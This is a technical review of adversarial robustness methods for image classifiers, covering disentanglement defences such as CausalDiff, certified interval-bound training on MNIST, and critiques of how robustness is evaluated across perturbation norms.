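Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (2021), use adversarial examples as the extra signal. Their deep robust representation disentanglement network (DRRDN) takes both clean images and PGD examples made against the current model. One encoder computes features, and two small networks extract a class code and a second code from them. The training loss combines six terms:

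- a classifier must predict the correct class from the class code, for clean and attacked images alike;
- a discriminator must tell the features of clean images from those of attacked ones;
- the class code must fool that discriminator;
- the second code must leave the class classifier as uncertain as possible;
- the two codes must share little information, according to a network that estimates this from matched and shuffled pairs;
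- the two codes together must allow a reconstruction of the original features.

The second code is thus an unusual content code, since its main task is to record whether someone has attacked the image.

The theory behind the third term comes from generative adversarial networks. With the best possible discriminator, the loss equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{attacked}})-\log 4$, where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero only if the class codes of clean and attacked images have the same distribution. But the distributions can match even when every answer is wrong, as would happen if an attack swapped the codes of the cats and dogs in a balanced dataset of the two. Only the first term, which is ordinary adversarial training, rules this out.

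At test time, DRRDN keeps only the encoder, the class code and its classifier. These form a conventional network without randomness, which PGD can attack directly, so the results are easier to trust than those of a defence that cleans its input. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, DRRDN kept 52.21% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 51.33% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 85.76% on clean images. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly trades off clean accuracy against robustness, kept 50.32% and 49.11% under the same two attacks. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 96.78% for DRRDN and 95.73% for TRADES. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, which could well remove a lead of one or two points.

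Yang and colleagues tested where the perturbation goes by rebuilding the features of MNIST digits from mixed pairs of codes and giving them to a standard classifier fine-tuned on such mixtures. Taking the class code from the attacked image lowered accuracy only from 99.31% to 99.02%, while taking the second code from it lowered accuracy to 95.82%. Most of the harmful change had therefore gone into the second code, as intended, at least for the kind of attack used in training. Removing the penalty on shared information lowered MNIST accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by only half a point, to 96.25%.

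### Keeping the brittle features in a separate code

Throwing away brittle features costs clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, define the two kinds of feature for labels $y=\pm1$. A feature $h$ is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,h(x)]\ge\rho$ for some positive $\rho$, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

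for some positive $\gamma$. A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

The paper's example has seven features, each with the correct sign 80% of the time. Four have size 0.01 and three have size 1. A majority vote of all seven signs is right 96.7% of the time, and a vote of the three large ones 89.6%. (The paper gives 94.4% and 88.0%, but its sums leave out some factors.) An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can give all four small features the wrong sign, which makes the seven-feature vote always wrong. The vote of the three large features is unaffected, so the best classifier depends on whether an attacker is present.

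Their answer is to keep both kinds of feature in separate codes, $r$ and $n$, which two encoders compute without any decoder. A shared classifier $f$ can read both codes, or one of them with zeros in place of the other. If all three versions train only on the correct labels, nothing distinguishes the codes. Adversarial asymmetric training (AAT) breaks this symmetry as follows:

1. Attack the version that reads both codes, and keep the result $x'$ if the prediction changes to some wrong class $\hat y$.
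2. Train the robust path to give the original label and the non-robust path to give the wrong one:

$$L\big(f([r(x'),0]),\,y\big)+L\big(f([0,n(x')]),\,\hat y\big).$$

If an attack makes the classifier label an image of a cat as "dog", the robust code has to keep the evidence for "cat" and the other code has to contain the faint evidence for "dog". A stronger version, AAT++, also attacks each path separately and trains on the results.

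The table gives the percentage accuracy of a large network (WideResNet34) on CIFAR-10. The attack on the robust path is 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean, both codes | Clean, robust path | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one encoder | – | 90.0 | 39.9 | 84.0 |
| AAT | 95.2 | 91.1 | 21.7 | 81.7 |
| AAT++ | 94.1 | 88.7 | 39.9 | 82.5 |

At the usual budget, separating the codes added no robustness to plain adversarial training. With a smaller network, AAT++ was about two points worse (33.5% against 35.7%). Its advantage is that the same model also has a path with 94% clean accuracy, but a user has to know when that path is safe to use. Wang and colleagues suggest treating an image as adversarial if the two codes lead to different predictions. On an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, this rule was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 50%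 for guessing. The attacks in that test did not try to make the two paths agree. Because AAT++ trains the non-robust path to follow any perturbation, an attacker who can fool the robust path should be able to fool the other easily.

They also trained the three-path model on the separate "robust" and "non-robust" images that Ilyas and colleagues published. The robust path then had 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, so training on images made to contain mainly robust features did not produce a robust encoder.

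### Varying the thickness of a digit

*Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts a VAE in front of an unmodified classifier. It divides the VAE's variables into class-shared codes, such as stroke thickness, and class-unique codes, such as whether a 2 has a loop at the bottom. The class-shared codes are trained with the usual VAE loss plus a heavily weighted penalty on statistical dependence among those codes. The class-unique codes come from a second network, trained on labelled clean images, that places each class in its own Gaussian cluster.

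FM-Defense first checks for signs of an attack. It takes 20 codes of an MNIST digit, changes each of them 100 times within its normal range, decodes the results and classifies every variant. A real 7 should remain a 7 as its strokes thicken, but a perturbation tailored to one exact image should lose its effect. FM-Defense flags the digit as suspicious if too many variants change class. It rejects suspicious digits that fall far below the thresholds, rebuilds the others from both sets of codes and passes the reconstructions to the classifier.

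On MNIST, the reported accuracy was 99.8% under the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3, 98.78% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 99.7% under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. All three attacks targeted the classifier alone, and the attacker did not know about the VAE. The first figure is higher than the defended system's 98.3% accuracy on clean digits, probably because the paper's overall measure also counts rejecting an attacked image as a success.

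The detector is also much weaker than the "nearly 100%" claimed in the paper. When it caught 99.9% of the Carlini–Wagner examples, it accepted only 13% of clean digits. With the best balance between the two rates, it caught 85–93% of attacked digits and accepted 75% of clean ones. With a strict threshold, nearly every digit goes through reconstruction, so the result depends mostly on the VAE.

The network that computes the class-unique codes is an obvious target for an attacker who knows the defence, because nothing in its training makes it robust. If a perturbation moved a 3 into the cluster for 8, the decoder would draw a clean 8, so the purifier would strengthen the attack. Wang and colleagues propose choosing a VAE at random for each session to prevent this, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge that the attacks they used may have been too weak.

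### The causal graph behind CausalDiff

CausalDiff, from Zhang and colleagues, has the most ambitious results of the four methods and trains on no adversarial examples at all. It assumes that two hidden causes produce an image $X$. The class code $S$ causes both the image and its label $Y$, while the content code $Z$ affects only the image:

$$p(x,y,s,z)=p(s)\,p(z)\,p(x\mid s,z)\,p(y\mid s).$$

For a photograph of a brown horse, $S$ should describe what makes it a horse, and $Z$ should describe the background and the colour of the horse's coat.

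CausalDiff generates images with a diffusion model, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in an image $x_t$ with noise level $t$. CausalDiff also gives this network both codes, $s$ and $z$. At each layer, the network multiplies the features by a factor set by $z$ and adds an amount set by $s$. Zhang and colleagues intend the addition to change the meaning of the picture and the multiplication to change only its style.

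Training tries to make the codes informative about the image and its label. For this graph, the information that the two codes contain about the two observed variables is

$$I(S,Z;\,X,Y)=I(S;Y)+I(S,Z;\,X)-I(S;Z)-I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. The last term depends only on the data, so training ignores it. If the codes followed the graph exactly, $I(S;Z)$ would be zero, but an encoder can easily produce codes that overlap. A further limit on $I(S,Z;\,X)$ keeps unimportant detail out of both codes. The loss that results is

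$$\alpha\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,s,z)-\epsilon\|_2^2+\gamma\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(s,y)+\eta\,I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(S;Z)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(s,z\mid x)\,\|\,q(s,z)\big).$$

The first term rewards codes that help remove the noise, the second requires $s$ to predict the label, and the KL term limits the total information, as in a VAE.

The third term separates the codes. An auxiliary network learns to predict $s$ from $z$, and the loss compares its success on matched pairs with its success on shuffled ones:

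$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}=\mathbb E_{p(s,z)}[\log p_\theta(s\mid z)]-\mathbb E_{p(s)}\mathbb E_{p(z)}[\log p_\theta(s\mid z)].$$

Suppose $s$ has two equally common values, "horse" and "ship", and the background in $z$ indicates the correct one 80% of the time. The average log-probability is $-0.50$ on matched pairs and $-0.92$ on shuffled ones, and the penalty is the difference, 0.42. The true mutual information is 0.19. The penalty is never below the true value as long as the auxiliary network is accurate. If the background carried no information about the class, both averages would be equal and the penalty would be zero.

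The separation term matters less than its place in the theory suggests, because most of the measured robustness was present without it in two tests. Without purification, CausalDiff had 69.14% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the term and 65.04% without it. Larger weights on the term made the diffusion model collapse. The other test was a pilot study on artificial data built to follow the causal graph. At the largest perturbation budget, the disentangled model kept 71.8% accuracy and a model with a single code for everything kept 61.4%. An ordinary classifier had already fallen to zero at a fifth of that budget.

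### Purifying an image and inferring its codes

CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages:

1. It purifies the image with the same diffusion model, run without the codes. In each of five steps, it adds a little random noise, measures how badly the model predicts that noise, and changes the image to reduce the error. A lower error means that the model considers the image more typical of its training data.
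2. It infers the codes. Starting from the encoder's output, it takes ten steps that adjust $s$ and $z$ so that the diffusion model, given those codes, predicts the noise in the purified image better.
3. It classifies the adjusted $s$ and ignores $z$.

CausalDiff's first stage uses only the 50 lowest noise levels, because heavier noise hides the perturbation that the model is supposed to remove. With this restriction, purification followed by a standard classifier kept 74.61% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack, compared with 53.32% for an earlier version that drew from all noise levels.

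The table shows percentage accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. StAdv is the attack that bends an image slightly. RDC, the robust diffusion classifier, is a purifying defence that picks whichever class label best explains the image.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 | AutoAttack, L2 0.5 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff, all stages | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |
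| Without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 | 81.77 |
| Encoder alone | 91.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported | – |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |

The encoder's row shows that separating class information on clean images does not by itself make a classifier robust. On correctly classified clean images, plots of the class codes show a cluster for each class, with some overlap among dogs, cats and birds, and the content codes show no such pattern. The encoder therefore seems to separate the two kinds of information on natural images. But a classifier that used the encoder's class code directly had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. If CausalDiff is robust, the robustness comes from the purification and the search for better codes.

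The headline figures for the other datasets cover different tests. The 56.25% on CIFAR-100 is a single result, under L-infinity AutoAttack. It is about three points above RDC's 53.12%, a gap within the margin of error for a sample of this size. CausalDiff's clean accuracy there is 65.62%, 15 points below RDC's. The 82.62% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, averages two AutoAttack results of 80.86% each with 86.13% on foggy images, and fog is not an adversarial attack. An adversarially trained network scored 80.47% in the L2 test, almost matching CausalDiff.

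### Whether the 83% would survive a stronger attack

At the usual L-infinity budget, 83.01% is nine points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. Zhang and colleagues did take the most important precaution, computing the gradients for their white-box attacks through the entire process, including purification, the search for codes and the final classification.

The purification and the search also draw fresh noise each time, so a fair attack needs to average gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The paper describes this averaging, over 20 draws, only for a separate attack that uses BPDA. CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy in that test. But DiffPure, another diffusion defence, kept 81.40% under the same attack and only 53.12% under AutoAttack. The BPDA attack can therefore overestimate a diffusion defence's robust accuracy by 28 points,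 which makes CausalDiff's result weak evidence of robustness. No reported test combines exact gradients with averaging.

The StAdv results are suspicious too. StAdv reduced four networks with standard adversarial training to 3–5% accuracy, while three networks that combine adversarial training with causal methods kept 49–82%. CausalDiff without purification scored 91.21% on 512 images both with and without the attack. The model may be very robust, but the attack may also have lacked a useful gradient.

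The code search raises a more specific doubt. It starts from the output of an encoder that AutoAttack fools every time, and takes ten steps with a learning rate of only 0.00001. Unless the gradients are very large, the codes must stay close to where they started, so an image that fools the encoder should usually still fool the classifier after the search. Yet the search raises accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack from 0.00% to 69.14%. Either small changes to the codes greatly affect the classification, or the search mostly makes the gradients harder to use. Boytsov's front ends showed that the second is possible. They barely altered the image, but they defeated AutoAttack until the attacker left them out of the gradient calculation.

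An evaluator could check this with little compute by making adversarial examples against the encoder alone and testing the complete system on them. The paper does not report that test. A thorough direct attack would take much longer, because CausalDiff needs about five seconds to classify an image, compared with 0.011 seconds for a conventional network. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step would require 2,000 classifications, or nearly three hours per image, not counting the time needed to compute gradients. CausalDiff may still be more robust than its rivals, but the 83.01% is an upper bound on its robustness from a test that probably favours the defence.

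### Does better separation go with more robustness?

Ness and colleagues asked whether the degree of separation predicts robustness across models. They trained four models (CAMA, CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE) on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, twelve networks in all. CAMA is a VAE with separate variables for different causes. CaaM uses an attention map to select class features and treats the rest as content. CausalAdv projects the features onto two perpendicular sets of directions, and DICE masks the pixels that a reference classifier depends on most. CausalAdv and DICE also use adversarial training.

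The main measure is distance correlation. For a set of images, one computes the distance between every pair of class codes and between every pair of content codes, centres both tables of distances, and correlates them. The result $\mathrm{DC}(S,Z)$ is zero if the codes are independent, so $1-\mathrm{DC}(S,Z)$ measures separation. Two more measures are the distance correlations of each code with the image, and the last two measure how well a decoder can rebuild the pixels from each code.

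Ness and colleagues ran seven attacks: PGD with 20 and 40 steps in both L2 and L-infinity, the fast gradient sign method, and two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The budgets were 1.0 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, the latter about a tenth of the 0.3 usually used on MNIST. Separation had a correlation of $-0.820$ with how many points of accuracy a model lost under attack ($p=0.001$), and they conclude that decorrelating the codes is strongly associated with robustness. Separation's correlation with accuracy under attack was only 0.429 and not statistically significant.

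A drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness when the models start from such different levels. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, show the problem:

| Model | Adversarial training | Separation | Clean | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | no | 0.930 | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| CausalAdv | yes | 0.845 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| DICE | yes | 0.332 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| CaaM | no | 0.064 | 83.6 | 4.5 |

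CAMA loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy partly because its clean accuracy is low to begin with, at only 15.2% on CIFAR-100. At the other end, CaaM has the largest effect on the correlation, with poor separation, high clean accuracy and no adversarial training. Leaving out its three networks weakens the correlation in the published data from $-0.82$ to $-0.48$, which is no longer significant with nine data points.

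CausalAdv and DICE are both adversarially trained, so comparing them removes the largest difference in training. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's separation was 0.896 and DICE's was 0.196, but their average accuracies under attack were close, at 23.7% and 22.3%. In DICE's training run on that dataset, separation kept rising after accuracy under PGD began to fall.

After the change of measure, networks still tended to have lower accuracy under attack when a decoder could recover more pixel detail from their content codes ($r=-0.725$, $p=0.008$). This raises a concern about designs that use the content code to hold all the detail that the class code leaves out, but twelve networks from four designs are too few to show that the detail causes the weakness.

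Stronger attacks also change the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with L-infinity AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, DICE kept 37.51% accuracy, two versions of CausalAdv kept 24.36% and 8.76%, and CAMA kept 3.38%. DICE was the most robust of these three methods, although it had the weakest separation of the three in the 2023 study. The networks tested were different from those Ness and colleagues had trained.

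## Adversarial training and certified training on MNIST

On MNIST, DRRDN and TRADES both kept about 96% accuracy under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, although neither kept much more than 50% on CIFAR-10. Such scores make MNIST look nearly solved, and certified training strengthens the case by proving that about 94% of test digits withstand every attack within that budget. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) made the main case against this view in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, arguing that the usual budget happens to suit the dataset and that the best defence of the time fails outside it.

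### The adversarially trained network

Mądry and colleagues used a fairly small network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. They trained it on adversarial examples made with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, and it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 99.2%, but the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

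The adversarially trained network kept 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40-step PGD, 91.8% under one run of 100 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Short steps may explain part of this drop, as in the original tests of ADP, because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide.

They published the network and challenged others to attack it. In 2018, a new attack from Tianhang Zheng and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 88.79%. Schott and colleagues got 88% by running many L-infinity attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image. These figures are upper bounds, but outside attacks lowered the measured accuracy by only about a point. Under the same kind of scrutiny, the ADP ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

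Adversarial training needs a large enough network and a strong enough attack. When Mądry and colleagues tried PGD training on very small networks, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them. Training on single-step examples at this budget gave no robustness to PGD.

### Training on interval bounds

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which PGD training may underestimate. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel with the range of values it can take and propagates these ranges through the network one layer at a time.

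If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, and the layer computes $Wx+b$, its outputs lie between

$$l' = W^+l + W^-u + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad u' = W^+u + W^-l + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. A ReLU, the usual non-linear step, replaces negative numbers with zero, so one applies it to both ends of the range.

In a small example, a single neuron computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-0.5)$ from an image with two pixels, $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.2$. With a budget of 0.3, the pixels can range over $[0.6, 1]$ and $[0, 0.5]$, since no pixel can go below 0 or above 1. The minimum of $h$ is therefore $1.2-0.5-0.5=0.2$, and the maximum is $2-0-0.5=1.5$. If the correct class is A and the logits are $z_A=2h$ and $z_B=h+0.1$, then $z_A$ is at least 0.4 and $z_B$ is at most 1.6.

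IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss on these worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Here that loss is 1.46, compared with 0.31 on the clean image. But the two bounds cannot be reached together, because $z_A$ is lowest when $h=0.2$ and $z_B$ is highest when $h=1.5$. The true worst case is $h=0.2$, where the logits are 0.4 and 0.3 and the loss is 0.64. The answer there is still A, so the classifier is robust on this image, although the interval bounds fail to prove it.

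Bounding the difference $z_A-z_B=h-0.1$ directly would fix this example. The same loss of information occurs between earlier layers in a deep network, and the error grows exponentially with depth. Training counteracts this growth by shrinking weights and switching neurons off, which also limits what the network can learn.

Tighter bounds exist, but they usually give worse networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the shape of the loss, which is smoother and more continuous with the loosest bounds. Most recent methods therefore keep intervals and make them less pessimistic by combining them with an attack:

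- SABR runs PGD first and then pushes only a small box around the adversarial example through the network.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum, $(1-\tau)L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\tau L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$.

These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds. After training, a separate verifier provides the guarantee by checking the network on each test image. It starts with approximate bounds and, where they are inconclusive, splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off. With $n$ undecided neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, so a network is easy to verify only if few neurons can switch within the perturbation budget.

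### What the proofs establish at 0.1 and 0.3

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with one architecture, one verifier and carefully tuned settings. The table gives some of their MNIST results in per cent. They attacked the PGD-trained networks with AutoAttack, and the others with PGD and the verifier's own search for counterexamples.

| Training | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
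|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 |
| IBP | 0.1 | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 |
| TAPS | 0.1 | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
| PGD | 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| IBP | 0.3 | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| TAPS | 0.3 | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |

TAPS has the highest certified accuracy at both budgets. At 0.3, its true robust accuracy lies between 93.95% and 94.66%, a difference of 71 digits out of 10,000, and no attack within that budget can push it below 93.95%. This is the strongest evidence that MNIST is nearly solved. The certified accuracy of TAPS is also well above the original challenge network's accuracy under attack.

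The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the PGD-trained networks within 1,000 seconds each, so their zeros do not mean that they are fragile. The certified networks had as few as a third as many neurons that switched within a perturbation budget of 0.1, which helps to explain why the verifier succeeds on them.

Progress at 0.3 has been slow. The best published figure before this benchmark was 93.62%, and better tuning alone raised plain IBP from 93.10% to 93.80%. TAPS, at 93.95%, now leads plain IBP by only 15 digits in 10,000. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched each method's settings automatically on CIFAR-10 and similarly found that progress at larger budgets had stalled. They also criticise choosing settings on the test set, a common practice that Mao and colleagues followed. On CIFAR-10,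 settings chosen on separate validation images always gave worse results. The proofs for the MNIST test digits remain valid, but 93.95% is probably a slightly optimistic estimate for new digits.

Much of the newest work is on photographs, where there is far more room for improvement. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the benchmark is 35.41%. De Palma trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) claims the highest certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 among training methods for ReLU networks.

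Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) took MNIST networks trained at a perturbation radius of 0.3 and checked them at 0.2 on 300 digits. For the IBP network, a leading existing verifier certified 81.67% of the digits and the new one 83.33%, a difference of five digits, while 86.00% were still classified correctly under PGD attack. These networks are much weaker than those of Mao and colleagues, so the results help compare the verifiers but don't show the best possible MNIST accuracy.

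The remaining failures fall largely on the same digits. Mao and colleagues took six certified networks, each trained with a different method, and counted how many could be certified on each test digit at 0.3. All six could be certified on 9,180 digits and none on 452. If the networks had failed independently, about zero joint failures would be expected. Even choosing the best of the six for each digit would certify only 95.48%, so an ensemble of them has little to gain. Mao and colleagues suggest that some digits are intrinsically harder.

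### Why 0.3 is an easy budget for MNIST

Schott and colleagues call MNIST solved only if a model has at least 99% accuracy on clean digits and its adversarial examples make sense to people, in that they start to look as if they could belong to either class. This definition does not require a high score at any one perturbation budget, and they first argue that a high score at a budget of 0.3 is easy to get.

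Most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white. A defender can round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. Rounding at 0.5 removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a fully black or white pixel, so a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 goes back to 0. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up with a different rounded value, and most of these lie along the edges of the strokes. A digit with no such pixels would be provably robust to these attacks, whatever classifier follows the rounding.

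An ordinary convolutional network had 0% accuracy at 0.3. A similar network with rounding, trained only on clean digits, had 64% accuracy. The attacks on it included transferred examples, gradient-free methods and a substitute gradient for the rounding step, so simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

Schott and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network is not much better than rounding. This is true of the median distance to an adversarial example (the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%), which is 0.34 for both. But at a budget of 0.30, the adversarially trained network is 24 points more accurate. Its accuracy falls sharply just beyond the budget used in training, from 88% at 0.30 to 50% at 0.34.

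The trained weights show that the network had learned something close to rounding by itself. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$ for each pixel. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still produces zero.

Thresholding explains only part of the adversarially trained network's robustness. Adversarial training must also have changed the later layers in useful ways, because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test digit. The rounding network did much better, possibly because rounding also protects white pixels, which a one-sided threshold leaves exposed.

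Rounding makes the classifier less robust to L2 perturbations, because a change of 0.5 then has the same effect on the network as turning a black pixel white, which normally takes a change of 1. An L2 budget of 1.5 can completely flip two purely black or white pixels without rounding ($\sqrt2\approx1.41$) and nine with it ($0.5\times\sqrt9=1.5$).

### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

The table gives Schott and colleagues' results for four classifiers. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy under the best attack for each digit, followed by the median distance to an adversarial example.

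| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 (0.08) | 8 (1.1) | 19 (9) |
| Network with rounding | 98.5 | 64 (0.34) | 3 (0.9) | 38 (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 22 (0.19) | 53 (1.5) | 34 (10) |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8 | 88 (0.34) | 35 (1.4) | 0 (4) |

The adversarially trained network is somewhat more robust in L2 than the ordinary one, but it is the least robust of the four classifiers in L0, where an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. Changing four of the 784 pixels is enough to make it misclassify half the digits. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training image and has no defence, is more robust than the adversarially trained network in both L2 and L0.

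The L2 result contradicts the original paper, in which Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reported quite good accuracy at L2 budgets as large as 4.5. At a budget of 1.5, the version of PGD that Schott and colleagues tried left 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left 37%. The Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary, like the last attack on ADP, but uses only the predicted class. The difference probably arises because the threshold filters give a zero gradient at every pixel below the threshold, so PGD gets no gradient information indicating that raising a black pixel much further would help.

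A simple example shows how the two kinds of robustness come apart. Suppose images of class A have one pixel at 1 and a hundred pixels at 0.6, while images of class B have the single pixel at 0 and the hundred at 0.4. One classifier looks only at the single pixel and the other only at the average of the hundred, each with its boundary at 0.5. These are the smallest changes that fool them:

| Classifier uses | L-infinity | L2 | Pixels changed |
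|---|---|---|---|
| The single pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The average of the hundred | 0.1 | 1.0 | 17 |

At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower all hundred pixels from 0.6 to 0.3, so a classifier adversarially trained for that budget has to rely on the single pixel. It resists the attack used in training, but changing that one pixel makes it misclassify the image.

A natural remedy is to train against several norms at once. If $\mathcal S_\infty$, $\mathcal S_2$ and $\mathcal S_0$ are the perturbations allowed in each norm, the objective becomes

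$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal S_\infty\cup\,\mathcal S_2\cup\,\mathcal S_0} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

To defend against several norms at once, the defender can run one attack per norm on each image and train on the attacked image with the highest loss. The defender can also train on the average of the losses, which is less strict because a low loss in one norm can offset a high loss in another.

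Such training cannot always succeed. In the example, an attacker can produce an image with the single pixel at 0 and the hundred pixels at 0.6 either from class A, by changing one pixel, or from class B, by raising a hundred pixels by 0.2. Any label a classifier gives this image is wrong for one of the two classes, so no classifier can withstand both a one-pixel attack and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3, although it is possible to withstand either one alone. Real digits contain far more redundant information than this example, so the conflict on MNIST could be much milder.

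The evaluation should be as strict as the objective and count a digit as robust only if every attack in every norm fails on it. By that measure, a classifier's accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy in any single norm. For the four classifiers above, it is 0% for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, at most 3% with rounding and at most 22% for nearest neighbour.

Adversarial training does improve robustness in the norm used for training. Qian's L2 adversarially trained network, the baseline for the fractal ensemble, kept 69.8% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, compared with 35% at 1.5 for the network trained in L-infinity. The attacks differed, and Qian did not use the Boundary Attack, so the true gap may be smaller. Certified training has less to offer in L2. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to L-infinity because no deterministic method for other norms works on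 networks of useful size.

### Some digits are more vulnerable than others

Average accuracy over the ten digits can hide low robustness on one of them. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured the robustness of each class on six datasets. On MNIST, their adversarially trained network had over 95% accuracy under 40-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3, but the most and least robust digits were 6.00 percentage points apart. With ordinary training and clean images, the gap was 0.98 points.

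Across the datasets, most errors were between classes that look alike, such as 6 and 8 in a dataset of photographed house numbers. An attack that often turned one digit into another usually did the reverse as well.

The 6-point gap probably understates the problem, because it was measured with a fairly weak attack. On CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues found that most of the extra successes of stronger attacks were on classes that were already vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues had also seen signs of this imbalance in their MNIST network, whose last layer had very uneven biases for the ten digits. They suggested that the network had learned to predict the vulnerable digits less readily.

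Tian and colleagues suspected that the plain black background is one reason why MNIST scores are so high. They gave the digits coloured backgrounds and repeated adversarial training at a budget of 0.5, and the network then mostly confused digits that shared a background. But at 0.5 an attacker can turn black and white into the same grey, so the digit's shape probably becomes much less useful for classification. The experiment does not show what would happen at 0.3.

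### How much of the 2018 diagnosis still stands

In 2018, each new attack might have lowered the 88% further. Certified training has now proved at least 93.95% of test digits safe at the same budget, so no new attack within that budget can push accuracy below that figure. The argument about rounding still applies, because it concerns what the budget measures. Near-black and near-white pixels make a budget of 0.3 easier to withstand, whether robustness is tested with attacks or proved.

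PGD training now exceeds the required 99% clean accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, with 99.43%. The certified networks fall just short at that budget, with 98.74% or less. At a budget of 0.1, MTL-IBP has 99.18% clean accuracy and 98.37% certified accuracy.

These networks are still weak in other norms. The L-infinity certificates at 0.3 also cover L2 changes up to 0.3, but that is only a fifth of the L2 budget that Schott and colleagues used, and it doesn't cover changing a single pixel from black to white. Randomised smoothing gives better L2 guarantees, such as CEAR's 58% at 1.5, but those certificates cover only a small fraction of the usual L-infinity budget. The two sets of guarantees come from different classifiers, so they don't show that any one classifier is robust in both norms.

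Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as a chosen digit with at least 90% confidence. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network reached that confidence on images that no person would recognise as a digit. Certificates don't rule out such images, because each one covers only the neighbourhood of a real test image.

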